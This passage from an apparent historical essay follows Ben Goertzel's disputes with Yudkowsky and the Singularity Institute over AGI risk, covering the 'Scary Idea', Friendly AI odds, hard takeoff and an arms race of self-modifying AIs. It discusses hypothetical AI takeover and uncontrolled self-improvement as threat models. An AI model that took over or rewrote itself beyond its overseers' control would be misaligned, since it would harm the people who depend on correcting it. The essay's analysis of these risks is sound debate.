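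Goertzel and Pitt didn't think governments could hold rivals back. They argued that no government would give up useful AI products before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would convince the public that human-level AGI was close, and that nobody could say exactly which products were steps towards AGI. Once that achievement came, countries would have too much to gain by ignoring a ban. A forbidden AI project would also be much harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear test. A failed ban might therefore give the lead to countries that cared less about ethics. Goertzel and Pitt wanted careful people to build AGI soon, before better technology let careless groups build it by brute force.

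They thought it "remote and absurd" that any modern government would try to hold back the AI of 2012. The bills before Congress in December 2026 suggest that they underestimated how willing politicians are to restrain advanced AI.

### Goertzel as the Institute's director of research

In 2008, three years after Yudkowsky's warning about Novamente, the Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente LLC, provided the first funding for OpenCog, Novamente's successor. Goertzel also became the Institute's director of research.

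The biography *Ben Goertzel* described him as responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division. Goertzel later wrote, in an essay that IEET also published, that he never directed any of the Institute's research except OpenCog. He said that other people ran the rest, which suited him, and that they occasionally talked about working more closely together but never did.

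The appointment puzzled some of the Institute's followers. In *Advice for AI makers*, an online discussion from 2010, one of them asked how Yudkowsky and Goertzel had resolved their argument. Yudkowsky answered that each was convinced the other was "mostly harmless". Someone then asked how much of his judgment rested on thinking Goertzel reasoned sensibly about the risks, and how much on expecting him to fail. Yudkowsky replied, "Wholly perceived impotence." He could still believe that a finished Novamente would kill everyone, because he didn't expect Goertzel to finish it.

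The Institute had also hoped to gain credibility. Critics had said they wouldn't support an organisation that wrote no code, and that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials. According to a complaint from inside the Institute, quoted in the discussion, the Institute took on OpenCog and Professor Goertzel, and nothing changed. One reader worried that the title of research director would help Goertzel raise money for AGI and make the Institute look as if it didn't take the danger seriously. Goertzel had recently been helping a friend, Hugo de Garis, with a Chinese government-funded AI project at Xiamen University. The reader asked how the Institute could persuade anyone else to stop building AGI while Goertzel was doing this.

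Goertzel continued to argue for building AGI quickly. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit, which the Institute ran, that he had given a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now thought he had seven years left. He had always added that the ten-year estimate depended on people really trying.

By his account, the Institute's interest in OpenCog faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader. When the Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, he gave up the title because he had no research left to direct there. He stayed on as an adviser and said in October 2010 that this was going well.

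### The "Scary Idea"

In October, many commenters on Goertzel's blog said they hoped OpenCog would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100 percent sure an AGI was safe was committing the Holocaust. Goertzel responded on 29 October with an essay on the Institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that building advanced AGI without a proof of safety is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, but saw no good argument that it probably would. He identified four reasons behind the belief and answered each.

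| Reason for the Scary Idea | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to people. | This is plausible but uncertain. Great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
| Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them. | Human values have changed through history and take many forms. They are fairly robust. |
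| A hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it. | It is possible, but the path to a machine capable of one will be somewhat gradual. |
| A hard takeoff from an unproven design would very probably be disastrous. | Nobody knows. It depends on features of the AGI that experiments will identify. |

His second answer is weaker than it looks, because the wide variation in human values has all been among people with much the same brains. The history of Athens and Boston can't show how far a machine's values could move. In his last answer he admits that he doesn't know the odds. He could fairly say that the Institute hadn't shown disaster to be likely, but a builder needs some reason to think it unlikely.

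Goertzel still wanted experiments with early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, to come first. Humanity could then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. But he also argued that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress. If so, it is hard to see how people would agree to pause later, when the machines would be more useful and more companies would depend on them.

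His strongest reason for going ahead was that he expected advanced AGI to cure diseases and greatly lengthen life, so delay would mean more deaths. He joked that people who avoided building it because of speculative fears were killing his grandma. About 55 million of the world's roughly 7 billion people died in 2010, or 0.8 percent. Suppose AGI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Counting only people already alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. His argument is therefore a serious objection to waiting decades for a theory that may never come, but a much weaker one to a year of tests that might reduce the danger.

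Goertzel named Robin Hanson among the thinkers who knew the Institute's views and rejected the Scary Idea, and Hanson confirmed this in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He still doubted that a single machine would suddenly take over, or that a proof could restrain one that did. But he thought economic growth would probably speed up suddenly, and that competition would produce machines with values people disliked. He could accept this because each generation's values differ from those of its ancestors, and because he thought a world government set up to prevent such machines would be worse.

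### Better odds without a guarantee

In January 2012 Goertzel debated Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Muehlhauser began by listing points they seemed to share, including that AGI was likely that century, that it might destroy humanity, and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. He suspected that their real disagreement was about how to reason.

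Muehlhauser took probability theory and decision theory as his ideal. Goertzel used probability in his own designs but objected that the mathematical arguments for treating it as the one correct method assume a mind with unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser replied that a limited mind can still try to get as close to the ideal as possible.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also discussed an AI whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Such a machine could be highly intelligent by Goertzel's own definition, but he still felt that its goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's goals, which the machine wouldn't share. The disagreement matters to builders because, if great intelligence tends to replace stupid goals with better ones, a machine might recover from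 its makers' mistakes, and going ahead without a finished theory would be much less dangerous. Goertzel offered this idea only as an intuition.

A month later, Goertzel and Pitt published their nine ways to improve the odds of a good outcome. Besides teaching the AGI and building it soon, they suggested giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, keeping the first stages of self-improvement slow, and creating a community of AGIs that would support one another. They preferred to develop AGI in the open, where many people could look for faults. They admitted that terrorists could copy the work, but were somewhat reassured that terrorists had rarely turned published science into advanced technology.

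Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs that were "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. A machine with a 70 percent chance of being Friendly would arguably meet that standard, whereas Yudkowsky's 2005 standard required something close to 100 percent. A 70 percent chance would normally be too low, but it might be acceptable if doing nothing was not an option and every alternative was worse. Goertzel and Pitt thought humanity was roughly in that position.

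### What Goertzel and Yudkowsky say now

Goertzel repeated his main complaint in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of books by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought they had shown that a terrible outcome was possible, but that they often wrote as if they had shown it was likely. He also argued that many of their fears applied to machines built to maximise a reward, not to AI in general. He recalled that in the Institute's early years its supporters had expected Yudkowsky to solve Friendly AI almost any day, and that Yudkowsky had gradually come to see how hard it was.

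Yudkowsky has become stricter since he told Goertzel that work on Novamente could continue. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title extends his warning about Novamente to every project. Goertzel responded with the essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*.

In the 2026 podcast debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira questioned Goertzel about the same disagreement. Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky had once visited Webmind to tell the staff to stop their work, advice he still rejected. He called it dishonest and misleading to claim that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal. But he also said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty, and had not quite succeeded. When asked for the probability of doom, he jokingly answered π percent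 because he thought nobody could estimate it. He considered the world dangerous without AGI too, because of nuclear weapons and possible future inventions.

His forecasts have moved closer to the Institute's. In 2010 he wouldn't estimate the odds of a hard takeoff. He now expects human-level AGI in about 2029, give or take a few years, and expects its abilities to increase massively within the following six to twelve months. That increase might take only a week, he said, if the AGI weren't cautious about changing itself. He fears an arms race in which American and Chinese AIs each have to modify themselves faster than the other.

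Shapira asked Goertzel what he would do with a dial that halved the time everyone needed for their next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up, though he would have preferred one that could favour the right developers. He expected his own group to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government, and it would still be first if everyone went twice as fast. But it would have less time to use its lead. If his group needed three years and its nearest rival four, the dial would cut that lead from a year to six months. By his own estimate, his AGI might still be taking off when the rival's arrived.
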